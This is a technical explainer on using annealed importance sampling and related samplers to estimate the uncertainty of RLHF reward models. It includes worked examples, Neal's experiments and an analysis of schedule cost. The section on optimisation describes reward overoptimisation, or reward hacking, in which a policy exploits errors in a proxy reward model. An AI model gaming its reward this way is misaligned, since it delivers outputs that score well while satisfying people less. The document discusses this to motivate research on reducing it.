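# Annealed importance sampling and the uncertainty of learned reward models

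## Reward models and the uncertainty in them

A reward model is a neural network trained to give higher scores to the AI outputs that people prefer. Developers of language models use one because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers. Developers collect many such choices, train the reward model to predict them, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the language model being adjusted is called the policy.

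A reward model's scores are estimates from limited data, and some of them are wrong. A standard reward model outputs one number per answer, with no indication of how far off it might be. Annealed importance sampling (AIS), a statistical method for drawing samples from complicated probability distributions, is one possible way to estimate this uncertainty. What AIS would need to provide depends on how the scores are produced.

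### Training on comparisons

Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual way to build a reward model. Developers add a small linear layer, the head, to a pretrained language model. The head turns the network's final internal representation of a prompt x and response y into a single number, r(x, y), and θ denotes the parameters that training adjusts. Each training example consists of a prompt, the response a labeller chose and the one they rejected.

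The Bradley-Terry model links scores to choices. It gives each item a positive strength and sets the probability that item 1 beats item 2 to its share of the two strengths combined. With strengths written as exponentials of rewards, this becomes

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A reward gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. The training loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed choice:

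loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

If the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31 and the gradient is nearly three times as large. Developers usually make only one pass through the data, to avoid overfitting.

The formula depends only on differences in reward. Adding 5 to every score for a given prompt changes no prediction, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the reward. Any claim about uncertainty must therefore be about differences in reward, unless a zero point is chosen first. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods, adds a term to the training loss of several models to pull their scores towards zero. Without this term, arbitrary offsets between those models would look like uncertainty about the reward.

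### From one parameter setting to a distribution

Training returns a single θ, but many values of θ usually fit a finite dataset about equally well and disagree on new inputs, as Gleave and Irving (2022) note in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten heads on one frozen language model, all with the same 50,000 or so comparisons. On four benchmark sets, the median variance of the ten scores for a preferred response was above 3.8. The gaps between preferred and rejected responses also varied substantially across heads, so different offsets alone do not explain the spread. Some of the spread probably reflects where training stopped, because the heads were trained for only half a pass through the data. The loss for a linear head on a frozen network is convex (bowl-shaped), so longer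 training would likely have brought the heads closer together.

Bayesian statistics offers a definition of the spread that does not depend on the training procedure. It has these parts:

- The prior, p(θ), is a probability distribution over parameter settings before anyone looks at the comparisons. For a linear head, a common choice is a Gaussian centred on zero.
- The likelihood, p(D | θ), is the probability of the observed choices D under a given setting. For Bradley-Terry it is the product of σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all comparisons, provided the labels are independent given the rewards.
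- The posterior, p(θ | D) = p(θ) p(D | θ) / p(D), is the distribution after taking the comparisons into account. The denominator p(D), the marginal likelihood, averages the likelihood over the prior and makes the total probability 1.

The summed training loss is the negative log-likelihood, so ordinary training searches for the peak of the likelihood. Training with a penalty on squared weights searches for the peak of the posterior under a Gaussian prior. A Bayesian analysis uses the whole posterior, not just its peak.

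To predict a new comparison, one averages over the posterior:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | D) = ∫ σ(r₁ − r₂) p(θ | D) dθ.

The posterior predictive distribution is an integral over the reward model's parameters. In practice, the integral becomes an average over sampled parameter settings, so a good sampler would be very useful. Suppose half the posterior puts the reward gap at 3 and the other half at −1. Plugging the mean gap of 1 into the logistic function gives a preference probability of 0.73, but the correct probability is the average of 0.95 and 0.27, or 0.61.

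Earlier work has applied Bayesian inference to small reward models. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) uses Bayes' rule to update a distribution over reward weights after each answer from a user. It draws posterior samples by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits parameter settings in proportion to their posterior probability. This is hard to extend to language models because they have far more parameters, so recent work often applies Bayesian inference only to the last layer, as in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026).

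### Ignorance and noise

The 0.61 in the example comes from two hypotheses that contradict each other. A posterior concentrated on a gap of 0.45 would also give 0.61, but the reward would then be known almost exactly. More comparisons would help only in the first case. Uncertainty that further data could reduce is called epistemic, and uncertainty that comes from randomness in the labels themselves is called aleatoric.

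For a label that is either 0 or 1, with p_θ for the probability that setting θ gives to a 1, the variance splits into two terms:

total variance = variance of p_θ over the posterior + posterior average of p_θ(1 − p_θ).

The first term is epistemic and the second is aleatoric. If the gap is equally likely to be 3 or −1, the total of 0.238 is the sum of an epistemic term of 0.117 and an aleatoric term of 0.121. If the gap is known to be 0.45, the total is the same, but the epistemic term is zero.

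Label noise can be large. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers and drew 300,000 labels from its Bradley-Terry probabilities. Of these, 33.6% differed from the noiseless label, for example by favouring the response with the lower reward, so even someone who knew the rewards exactly would have failed to predict about a third of the labels.

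*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) examines datasets in which several people judged the same material and finds that their disagreement is often structured rather than random, with judgements forming clusters or opposed camps. A preference probability of 0.5 can mean that everyone is indifferent, or that half the population firmly prefers each answer. Bradley-Terry represents both as a reward gap of zero. With enough data, the posterior over that gap can become very narrow around zero even when people are firmly divided.

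Good preference probabilities are therefore not enough. Gleave and Irving's reward models gave well-calibrated probabilities, in that roughly 80% of predictions made with 80% confidence were right. But when the researchers used those probabilities to pick the comparisons the model was least sure of, training on those comparisons did no better than training on a random selection. They conjecture that label noise varied so much from pair to pair that it obscured the epistemic uncertainty.

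### How optimisation finds the errors

Errors in a reward model matter more when a policy is optimised against it than they would in an ordinary sample of answers. Optimisation raises the probability of answers with high scores, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the model overrates it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. They let a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters play the role of the human labellers and called its score the gold reward. They then trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices and optimised policies against the proxies. One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As n grew, the gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. This is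 reward overoptimisation. For best-of-n the gold reward followed

gold reward = d(a − b·d),

where a and b are fitted constants and d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of responses has moved from the original policy's. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b). The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that overoptimisation persists across RLHF, selection at the time of use, and methods that train the policy on preferences directly with no separate reward model.

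Part of the mechanism is statistical. If the proxy score is the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, then selecting for a high score selects for both terms in proportion to their variances. When the noise has half the variance of the gold reward, a response that scores 3 points above average is expected to have a gold reward only 2 points above average. More optimisation still never lowers the expected gold reward in this model, so, as Gao and colleagues note, the observed decline needs a further cause. Errors that grow as the policy moves away from the training responses would be enough to produce it.

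Unequal errors make the problem worse, because the least reliable estimates are the most likely to be spuriously high. Banerjee and colleagues illustrate this with three options, the worst of which has by far the noisiest estimate. A policy optimised on the estimates alone had a 39% chance of doing worse than choosing uniformly at random, compared with 0.15% for a policy that also took the variances into account. The second policy used the true variances, which no real reward model supplies.

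Collecting more data helps, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues derive that the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. If M is the limiting factor, going from a thousand comparisons to a million multiplies the gain by about 1.4. Their experiments, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, fit this form well, although plain log M fits nearly as well in several of the settings. Under both forms the returns diminish steeply, which makes it more useful to know where a reward model is uncertain.

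### What a good estimate would be for

The most direct use is to lower the reward where it is uncertain. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a specific penalty for the case in which the uncertainty about a response's reward is Gaussian:

adjusted reward = mean − variance / (2c),

where c is the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. Take c = 1. A response with mean 3 and variance 4 drops to 1, below a response with mean 2 and variance 0.5, which drops only to 1.75. A wrong variance can just as easily demote the better response, and Hahami and colleagues say plainly that the term is useful only if it tracks true epistemic uncertainty.

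The other main use of this uncertainty is to decide which comparisons to collect. Gleave and Irving estimate that 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each would take more than four years of full-time work. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, choose queries with an approximate posterior over a head of about 512 parameters. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) chooses them with 100 samples from a learned posterior. Its method still predicted held-out preferences best when every method had only five samples, so the quality of the posterior seems to matter as well as the number of samples.

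### The argument for annealing

AIS starts with parameter settings drawn from the prior and moves them towards the posterior through a series of intermediate distributions, in which the comparisons count for progressively more. It weights each run to correct for the run's failure to keep up with the changing distribution. The method is attractive because its runs can start anywhere the prior allows, instead of where one training run ended. Five premises underlie the claim that this would yield calibrated uncertainty about a reward model, good enough to optimise against.

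1. The prior and the preference model make posterior spread a fair measure of error. If Bradley-Terry misdescribes how people choose, or the prior excludes the right reward function, the posterior can be narrow and wrong.
2. The path from prior to posterior is affordable despite concentration. As comparisons accumulate, the posterior shrinks onto a tiny part of the space that the prior covers, and the runs have to get there in a feasible number of steps.
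3. The runs find and correctly weigh every important region. If two separate families of parameter settings explain the data and all the runs end in one of them, the samples will agree with each other and the uncertainty will look small.
4. The required sampling steps can be carried out for a neural network. Each step needs a move that respects the current intermediate distribution, and an exact check of such a move involves every comparison in the dataset.
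5. The resulting uncertainty holds for the responses that an optimised policy will produce. These may look quite unlike the responses that labellers compared.

Having exact posterior samples without any computation would settle premises 2 to 4 but would not affect premises 1 and 5. How much each premise matters also depends on the use. Choosing comparisons from a fixed pool could still work if premise 5 failed, because it only requires the spread to rank the pairs in that pool sensibly. Penalising uncertain rewards during optimisation requires premise 5 to hold.

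Premises 1 and 5 are also connected. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when no Bradley-Terry reward reproduces people's preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward depends on the distribution of responses used in the comparisons. Optimising the policy changes that distribution, so a posterior could concentrate tightly on the best reward for the old policy and assign high probability to the wrong reward for the new one.

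## How annealed importance sampling works

AIS is a form of importance sampling, which estimates averages under one distribution using draws from another. Suppose the target is the posterior average of some quantity h(θ), such as the reward gap between two responses. Nobody can draw directly from the posterior of a typical reward model, but there may be a simpler distribution q(θ), the proposal, that is easy to draw from. Importance sampling takes N draws from the proposal and gives each one a weight,

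w = p(θ) p(D | θ) / q(θ).

The weight is large where the posterior puts more probability than the proposal does. The numerator is the posterior without its normalising constant p(D), so there is no need to know p(D) in advance. The average weight is itself an estimate of p(D), and the posterior average of h is estimated by

ĥ = sum of w·h(θ) / sum of w.

Statisticians call this estimate self-normalised because it divides by the total weight. It always lies between the smallest and largest sampled values of h, as Llorente and Martino (2025) point out in *Optimality in importance sampling*. It is biased for any finite number of draws but converges to the right answer as the number grows.

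### When a few weights dominate

The prior, the obvious choice of proposal, rarely works for a model with many parameters. With this proposal, each draw's weight is its likelihood, which measures how well the draw explains the comparisons. *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams, 2015) describes the chance that random parameters model the data well as "vanishingly small".

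The problem appears with as few as six parameters. Suppose each has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a Gaussian posterior with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. Only about one prior draw in 1.2 million lands within two posterior standard deviations of the posterior mean on all six parameters. With a thousand draws, most of the weight would go to the few nearest the posterior mean, and the estimate would depend almost entirely on their values of h.

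Neal (1998), in *Annealed Importance Sampling*, the paper that introduced AIS to statistics, measures this loss with an adjusted sample size. Most later work calls it the effective sample size:

N / (1 + V) = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²),

where V is the variance of the weights after dividing them by their mean. It equals N if all the weights are the same and 1 if a single draw holds all the weight. If 999 draws have weight 1 and one has weight 999, the effective sample size is about 4. In the six-parameter example, it takes about 2.6 million prior draws to get the equivalent of one posterior draw.

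The formula comes from the variance of the self-normalised estimate, which for large N is roughly the average of w²(h − ĥ)² divided by N times the squared average weight. If h is unrelated to the weights, this splits into (1 + V)/N times the posterior variance of h. *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures* (2016) counts it as a drawback that the result depends on neither the sampled values nor the function h. That matters for reward gaps, because the parameter settings with the largest weights may also be the ones with unusual gaps. Neal therefore also uses an error estimate that does depend on h:

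(standard error of ĥ)² = sum of w²(h − ĥ)² / (sum of w)².

Neither number can reveal a region of the posterior that no draw has reached.

### The path from prior to posterior

Annealing moves from the prior to the posterior in many small steps instead of one large one. The idea comes from simulated annealing, a 1983 optimisation method in which a random search starts by moving freely and gradually becomes more selective. Simulated annealing is good at finding high peaks, but it isn't guaranteed to visit separate peaks in proportion to their probability. Neal corrected for this by attaching weights to the annealing runs. Jarzynski had independently described essentially the same method in physics a year earlier, mainly for estimating free energies.

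The usual intermediate distributions are the tempered posteriors on the geometric path. Without their normalising constants, they are

f_β(θ) = p(θ) p(D | θ)^β = p(θ) exp(−β · L(θ)),

where L(θ) is the reward model's training loss summed over all comparisons. At β = 0 this is the prior, and at β = 1 it is the posterior up to a constant. At β = 0.01, a hundred comparisons pull on the parameters about as hard as one does at β = 1.

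A schedule 0 = β₀ < β₁ < … < βₘ = 1 picks out the distributions that a run will pass through. (Neal numbers them in the opposite direction, from the posterior back to the prior.) Each run then goes as follows:

1. Draw θ₀ from the prior and set the log weight to 0.
2. For each k from 1 to m, add (βₖ − βₖ₋₁) · log p(D | θₖ₋₁) to the log weight. Then move from θₖ₋₁ to θₖ using a Markov transition Tₖ that leaves the tempered posterior at βₖ unchanged.
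3. Keep the final setting θₘ and its log weight.

The runs are independent, so any number of them can go in parallel. The order within step 2 matters because the weight has to be computed from the parameter setting before the move.

"Leaves unchanged" means that if θₖ₋₁ were an exact draw from the tempered posterior at βₖ, then θₖ would be one too. A Metropolis update, which has this property, proposes a small random change to the parameters and accepts it with probability min(1, f_β(new) / f_β(old)). Otherwise, it keeps the current parameters. Computing the ratio requires the likelihood of every comparison, so standard AIS takes a lot of computation on large datasets, as Zhang, Hsu and colleagues note in *Differentiable Annealed Importance Sampling and the Perils of Gradient Noise*.

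Suppose there are 100 comparisons and a very short schedule of β = 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. A reward model that treats every pair as a toss-up has a summed loss of 69.3. If one run has losses of 70, 62 and 55 just before its three reweightings, its log weight is −(0.1 × 70 + 0.3 × 62 + 0.6 × 55) = −58.6. Another run, with losses of 70, 60 and 52, has a log weight of −56.2, so it has about eleven times the weight of the first. In practice a program stores only the logarithms, because the likelihood of ten thousand comparisons is far too small for ordinary floating-point numbers. Before exponentiating, it subtracts the largest log weight from all of them, which leaves the self-normalised estimate unchanged because the common factor cancels.

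### Why the weights are valid

The difficulty is that nobody can compute the probability density of the endpoint θₘ, since many different trajectories lead to the same place. Neal's proof avoids this by treating the whole trajectory (θ₀, …, θₘ) as one draw in a larger space, where ordinary importance sampling applies. Write fₖ for the unnormalised tempered posterior at βₖ. The algorithm generates trajectories with density

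F = p(θ₀) T₁(θ₁ | θ₀) ⋯ Tₘ(θₘ | θₘ₋₁).

Now imagine a process that starts from the posterior and runs backwards to the prior. Its unnormalised density is

B = fₘ(θₘ) Rₘ(θₘ₋₁ | θₘ) ⋯ R₁(θ₀ | θ₁),

where each Rₖ is the reversal of the corresponding transition:

Rₖ(θ | θ′) = Tₖ(θ′ | θ) fₖ(θ) / fₖ(θ′).

Because Tₖ leaves its tempered posterior unchanged, Rₖ is a normalised probability distribution over θ. Integrating B over θ₀, then θ₁, and so on up to θₘ₋₁ therefore removes the reversals one at a time and leaves fₘ(θₘ), the unnormalised posterior. This means the endpoint of B follows the posterior, and B can serve as the target for importance sampling with F as the proposal.

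The importance weight is B/F. Every transition probability appears once above and once below the line, so they all cancel. What remains is

w = f₁(θ₀)/f₀(θ₀) × f₂(θ₁)/f₁(θ₁) × ⋯ × fₘ(θₘ₋₁)/fₘ₋₁(θₘ₋₁).

The prior also cancels within each factor, leaving p(D | θₖ₋₁) raised to the power βₖ − βₖ₋₁. Taking logarithms gives the sum in step 2 of the algorithm.

The expected value of w over trajectories drawn from F is the total mass of B, which is p(D). The average weight is therefore an unbiased estimate of the marginal likelihood, for any number of runs and any schedule. Similarly, the expected value of w·h(θₘ) is p(D) times the posterior average of h. Since p(D) is unknown, AIS estimates the posterior average by dividing the average of w·h(θₘ) by the average weight. This ratio is generally biased, even though both averages are unbiased. With a single run, for example, the weight cancels and the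 estimate is just h at the run's final state. The estimate is still consistent, meaning that it converges to the true posterior average as the number of runs goes to infinity.

The proof does not assume that a run reaches equilibrium at any temperature. If the transitions leave the state unchanged, every θₖ equals θ₀, the exponents on the likelihood sum to 1, and AIS reduces to importance sampling from the prior, which is valid but useless for most models. Better transitions reduce the variance of the weights but are not needed for correctness. This is an advantage over ordinary Markov chain Monte Carlo, where stopping too early leaves a bias that averaging over more runs of similar length cannot remove.

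Grosse and colleagues warn that an unbiased estimate of p(D) can still be far too low almost every time, with rare, enormous values raising the average. The logarithm of the estimate is too low on average. The chance that it exceeds the true log p(D) by more than b is below e^(−b), or under 0.7% for b = 5. There is no similar limit on how far it can fall below the true value, although for simulated data, reverse annealing from an exact posterior sample can provide an upper bound on log p(D).

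### Neal's test with a single mode

Neal tried the method on the six-parameter problem described above. The schedule had 200 distributions, with 40 values of β spaced evenly from 0 to 0.01 and 160 spaced geometrically from there to 1. At each distribution, the run made 30 Metropolis updates, using small, medium and large proposals in turn.

The normalised weights from 1,000 runs had a variance of 1.12, which gives an adjusted sample size of 472. The estimated mean of the first parameter was 1.0064, with a standard error of 0.0050, and the true value was 1. The estimated normalising constant was 0.000236, with a standard error of 0.000008, about one and a half standard errors below the true value of 0.000248. The runs used 6 million Metropolis updates in total, and the same number of draws from the prior would have been about as informative as two or three draws from the posterior.

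Neal also varied the amount of computation per run. The last column below gives the result each variant would produce with the same total computation as the original test.

| Variant | Cost per run | Variance of normalised weights | Effective sample size, 1,000 runs | Effective sample size, equal computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1.12 | 472 | 472 |
| Half the updates at each distribution | 0.5 | 2.18 | 314 | 629 |
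| Half the distributions | 0.5 | 2.72 | 269 | 538 |
| Twice the distributions | 2 | 0.461 | 684 | 342 |

For a fixed amount of computation per run, it was better to spread the updates over many distributions than to make many updates at each of a few. The shorter runs also did better overall on this measure, but I would not rely much on the exact ranking because the variances are themselves estimates from 1,000 runs. The problem was also very easy, with independent parameters and one mode, and the method had much more difficulty in a companion test with two separated modes.

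### How the spread of log weights sets the efficiency

The log weight is a sum of many small terms, so with a fine schedule and good transitions it should be approximately Gaussian. If it has mean μ and variance s, then the average of w is exp(μ + s/2) and the average of w² is exp(2μ + 2s). Dividing the second by the square of the first gives

1 + V = exp(s).

The effective sample size is therefore N/exp(s). A log-weight variance of 1 reduces it by a factor of 2.7, which is tolerable, but a variance of 5 reduces it by a factor of about 150, and a variance of 10 by about 22,000. For a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons, log weights can easily be in the thousands, so to keep the variance low, they must differ between runs by only a very small fraction of their size.

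A finer schedule reduces s. Neal analyses the ideal case, in which every transition produces an independent draw from its tempered posterior. With m evenly spaced steps, s is then approximately s₀/m, where s₀ depends on the prior and posterior. The computation needed for a given accuracy is proportional to m·exp(s₀/m), which is smallest at m = s₀, where the log-weight variance is 1. With fewer steps, too many runs end with negligible weights. Beyond s₀ steps, the extra computation per run outweighs the reduction in the number of runs needed. Whether AIS is practical for a reward model therefore depends largely on how s₀ grows with the number of parameters and comparisons.

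Real transitions are not ideal, and slow ones add variance. Runs that end up in different modes with different weights create additional variance, which adding more steps may not reduce.

### Resampling along the way

AIS has to carry every run to the end, even one whose weight drops early and will end up negligible. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) samplers, developed as a general method in Del Moral and Doucet's *Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers*, avoid this waste. They move all N parameter settings, called particles, along the path together. At chosen points, the algorithm draws N new particles from the current ones, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and then resets the weights to be equal. This tends to duplicate particles with large weights and remove those with small weights.

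A common rule is to resample whenever the effective sample size drops below some fraction of N. Setting the fraction to zero recovers AIS. *An invitation to sequential Monte Carlo samplers* (Dai, Heng and colleagues, 2020) describes how the algorithm can also use the particles to set the schedule, picking each new β so that the effective sample size of the new weights meets a set target. The estimate of p(D) from a non-adaptive SMC sampler is unbiased, as in AIS, but tuning the sampler on the same particles may introduce bias. The paper's remedy is to record the tuned settings and run the sampler again with them fixed, which takes about twice the computation.

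How much resampling helps depends on the schedule. Syed, Bouchard-Côté and colleagues (2024), in *Optimised Annealed Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers*, derive a formula for the relative variance of the estimated p(D), under the idealised assumption that transitions mix well and the weight updates are independent:

(1 + (exp(Δ/R) − 1)/N)^R − 1.

Here Δ is the total discrepancy accumulated along the schedule, which plays the same role as the log-weight variance s, and R is the effective number of stages between resamplings. AIS has R = 1. With 1,000 particles and Δ = 10, the relative variance is about 22 for AIS, which makes the estimate worthless, and 0.017 for ten equal stages. If the schedule is fine enough that Δ = 1, the relative variances are 0.0017 and 0.0011, so resampling hardly matters.

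This is a decent argument for plain AIS when long schedules are feasible. Resampling requires keeping all the particles in memory at once and communication between processors, whereas AIS can finish one run, save the result and start the next. Syed and colleagues' adaptive version of AIS, written for GPUs, ran 10 to 100 times faster than an existing adaptive AIS method at the same accuracy. Resampled particles may also share ancestors, so N equally weighted particles can contain much less information than N independent ones. Copying good particles also doesn't help find a region that all of them have missed.

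### Thermodynamic integration on the same path

Thermodynamic integration uses the tempered posteriors for a narrower purpose, which is to estimate the marginal likelihood. Let Z(β) be the normalising constant of f_β. Differentiating its logarithm with respect to β gives the average log likelihood under the tempered posterior at β. Since Z(0) = 1 and Z(1) = p(D),

log p(D) = ∫₀¹ (average of log p(D | θ) at β) dβ.

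In practice, one samples at a series of temperatures, averages the log likelihoods at each, and integrates the averages numerically. Malnati, Kralj and Olum (2026) point out in *Adaptive Model-Switch Thermodynamic Integration* that a temperature schedule that is too coarse misses sharp features of the integrand, and that a sampler that moves through the temperatures too quickly to equilibrate gives biased averages.

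The log weight of a single AIS run is a crude estimate of the same integral, with one sample per temperature and each interval represented by its left-hand end. The integrand's slope is the variance of the log likelihood, so the integrand never falls as β rises, and the left-hand sum is on average too low even with perfect transitions. AIS removes this error by averaging the weights instead of their logarithms. Stepping-stone sampling, a close relative, averages powers of the likelihood at each temperature and multiplies the averages, which also avoids the integration error. Malnati and colleagues show that stepping-stone sampling becomes the same as thermodynamic integration when the temperatures are closely spaced.

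The marginal likelihood can help to choose the prior, which affects the uncertainty of each reward, though it doesn't measure that uncertainty directly. Neal used AIS to compare Gaussian and Cauchy priors on the coefficients of a linear regression with 100 cases and ten predictors. With 1,000 distributions and 500 runs for each prior, the log marginal likelihoods were −158.68 and −158.24 respectively, each with a standard error of 0.04. The marginal likelihood was therefore 1.55 times higher under the Cauchy prior, which is weak evidence in its favour, though the ratio is measured precisely. The same calculation could compare prior widths for a linear reward head.

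### From weighted samples to a reward gap

N runs produce N weighted parameter settings. To estimate the reward gap between two responses to a prompt, one scores both responses with every setting and takes the difference each time. The subtraction cancels any constant that a setting adds to all scores for that prompt, along with any other errors that the two scores share. Comparing separate intervals for the two rewards would lose this cancellation.

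Suppose five runs give the following results:

| Reward gap | Relative weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 0.20 |
| 1.0 | 8 | 0.40 |
| 1.6 | 6 | 0.30 |
| 3.0 | 1 | 0.05 |

The posterior mean gap is the weighted average, 1.09, and the weighted standard deviation is 0.70. The 80% interval runs from 0.4 to 1.6, the points where the running total of the shares, sorted by gap, passes 10% and 90%. Averaging the logistic function of the gap with the same weights gives a 73% probability that a labeller prefers the first response.

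The standard deviation of 0.70 estimates the uncertainty in the reward gap given the comparisons, which is the quantity needed to penalize uncertain rewards. Neal's formula for the standard error of the mean gives 0.24, which estimates how far the 1.09 might be from the exact posterior mean because there were only five runs. More runs would shrink the standard error towards zero but wouldn't change the posterior's actual spread, which depends only on the preference data, the prior and the model.

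Five runs are far too few, and estimating an interval takes more runs than estimating a mean. With an effective sample size of 20, a 90% interval has roughly one effective draw beyond each end, so its endpoints depend mostly on chance. One way to improve the estimates with little extra computation is to continue each run with further transitions at β = 1 and average h over the extra settings, keeping the run's original weight. Neal cautions that each run's average should still count as a single data point when estimating the error, because the settings within a run are correlated.

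The same samples can score any number of response pairs without further annealing. The setting reached at an intermediate βₖ, together with the log weight accumulated up to that point, is a valid weighted sample from the tempered posterior at βₖ, so each run also provides estimates for that posterior.

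## What posterior concentration costs the sampler

Neal's constant s₀ is the number of evenly spaced temperatures at which the log-weight variance equals 1. It grows as the posterior narrows. For a posterior with a single Gaussian peak, a short calculation gives s₀ exactly and shows how many fewer temperatures are needed when they are better spaced.

### How fast the posterior narrows

Suppose a linear head computes the reward as a weighted sum of features. If the two responses in a comparison differ by x in some feature, the comparison adds p(1 − p)x² to the curvature of the summed loss along that feature's weight, where p is the predicted preference probability. At even odds and with x = 1, this is 0.25. The total curvature from the comparisons is the data precision, or inverse variance. After n such comparisons the precision is n/4, so the posterior standard deviation is about 2/√n, and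 halving it takes four times as much data. It is 0.2 after 100 comparisons and 0.01 after 40,000.

The Bernstein-von Mises theorem generalises this result. For large n, the posterior is approximately

Normal(θ̂, (nF)⁻¹),

where θ̂ is the peak of the likelihood and F is the Fisher information, the average curvature per comparison at the true parameters. Katsevich (2023), in *Improved dimension dependence in the Bernstein-von Mises Theorem*, proves a version for generalised linear models, which include a Bradley-Terry model with a linear head. The main conditions are that F is positive in every direction and that the prior is smooth and positive around the true parameters. A weight that only adds the same constant to every score violates the first condition, so its posterior stays as wide as its prior. Neural networks violate it much more severely. The theorem also assumes that the model is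 correct, but *Bernstein-von Mises Theorem for growing parameter dimension* (2013) gives error bounds that allow for misspecification, so a posterior can also concentrate neatly on a wrong answer.

The posterior needs a lot of data to become approximately Gaussian. Katsevich bounds the total variation distance between the posterior and its Gaussian limit, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. The bound is a model-dependent coefficient times d/√n, where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of comparisons. For logistic regression with Gaussian features, the coefficient is bounded by a constant, so n must be much larger than d² for the bound to be small. Earlier proofs needed n to be much larger than d³. With 1,000 parameters and 40,000 comparisons, d/√n is 5, and the bound is uninformative because total variation distance never exceeds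 1. Even a head with 512 parameters would need far more than 262,000 comparisons for the bound to be small.

The amount of compute annealing needs depends on how much the summed loss varies between samples at each temperature, not on the posterior being this close to Gaussian. A Gaussian model is a convenient way to calculate that variation.

### Temperature as an amount of data

Xi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Extrapolation of Tempered Posteriors*, work out the tempered posterior for the mean of n Gaussian observations. With prior variance σ₀² and observation variance σ², its precision is

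1/σ₀² + βn/σ².

The inverse temperature β and the number of observations n appear only as a product, so βn acts as an effective data size. With 40,000 comparisons, the tempered posterior at β = 0.01 is about as wide as an ordinary posterior from 400 comparisons.

The first few hundred comparisons narrow a wide prior far more than the last few hundred do. Most of the change along the geometric path therefore happens at very small β, and a schedule with equal steps places most of them where the distribution changes little.

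### A Gaussian example in full

In this example, d = 1,000 independent parameters each have a prior variance of 1. The likelihood is Gaussian and centred on the prior mean, with a data precision of Λ = 10,000 for each parameter, so each posterior standard deviation is about 0.01. About 40,000 even-odds comparisons would supply this precision if the two responses always differed by 1 in every feature and the signs of those differences were uncorrelated across features.

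The KL divergence of the posterior from the prior is

(d/2) × (log(1 + Λ) − 1 + 1/(1 + Λ)) ≈ 4,105 nats,

where a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms. Importance sampling from the prior needs on the order of e^4105 draws, a number with nearly 1,800 digits.

For AIS, assume perfect transitions, as in Neal's ideal case. (With such transitions nobody would need annealing, since the last one would deliver a posterior sample. The assumption isolates the cost of moving between temperatures.) The log weight is then a sum of independent terms, and its variance is

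s = sum of (βₖ − βₖ₋₁)² · v(βₖ₋₁),

where v(β) is the variance of the summed loss under the tempered posterior at β. Each parameter contributes Λθ²/2 to the loss, up to a constant, and has variance 1/(1 + βΛ) at β. The square of a zero-mean Gaussian variable with variance u has variance 2u², so

v(β) = dΛ² / (2(1 + βΛ)²).

With m equal steps, the sum is approximately the integral of v(β) from 0 to 1, divided by m:

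s ≈ dΛ/(2m).

Setting s to 1 gives m = dΛ/2, or 5 million temperatures. Most of these steps are wasted at larger β, since about 90% of the variance comes from β below 0.0009, where fewer than 0.1% of the steps are.

The best schedule makes every step contribute equally. The relevant quantity is the integral of the standard deviation of the loss,

B = ∫₀¹ √v(β) dβ = √(d/2) · log(1 + Λ) ≈ 206,

which Syed and colleagues call the global barrier. They show that, for fine schedules, the total variance is at least B²/m and that equal contributions achieve this minimum. A variance of 1 therefore takes

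m = B² = d(log(1 + Λ))²/2 ≈ 42,000 temperatures,

about 118 times fewer than with equal spacing. The schedule itself is

βₖ = ((1 + Λ)^(k/m) − 1)/Λ,

which multiplies the posterior precision by the same factor at every step. It is nearly linear close to zero and nearly geometric after that, much like the schedule Neal chose for the six-parameter test.

| Share of steps completed | β | Equivalent number of comparisons | Standard deviation of each parameter |
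|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0.0009 | 36 | 0.32 |
| 1/2 | 0.0099 | 396 | 0.10 |
| 3/4 | 0.1 | 4,000 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 1 | 40,000 | 0.01 |

### Why AIS grows with d and SMC with its square root

An AIS run keeps its weight from start to finish, so the variances of all the steps have to add up to about 1. With the best spacing, each of m steps contributes B²/m², for a total of B²/m, so m has to be B². An SMC sampler can resample after every step, which resets the weights, so only the variance of each individual step has to stay near 1. Setting B²/m² = 1 gives m = B, or 206 temperatures in the example. Since B is proportional to √d, schedule length grows with d for AIS and with √d for SMC.

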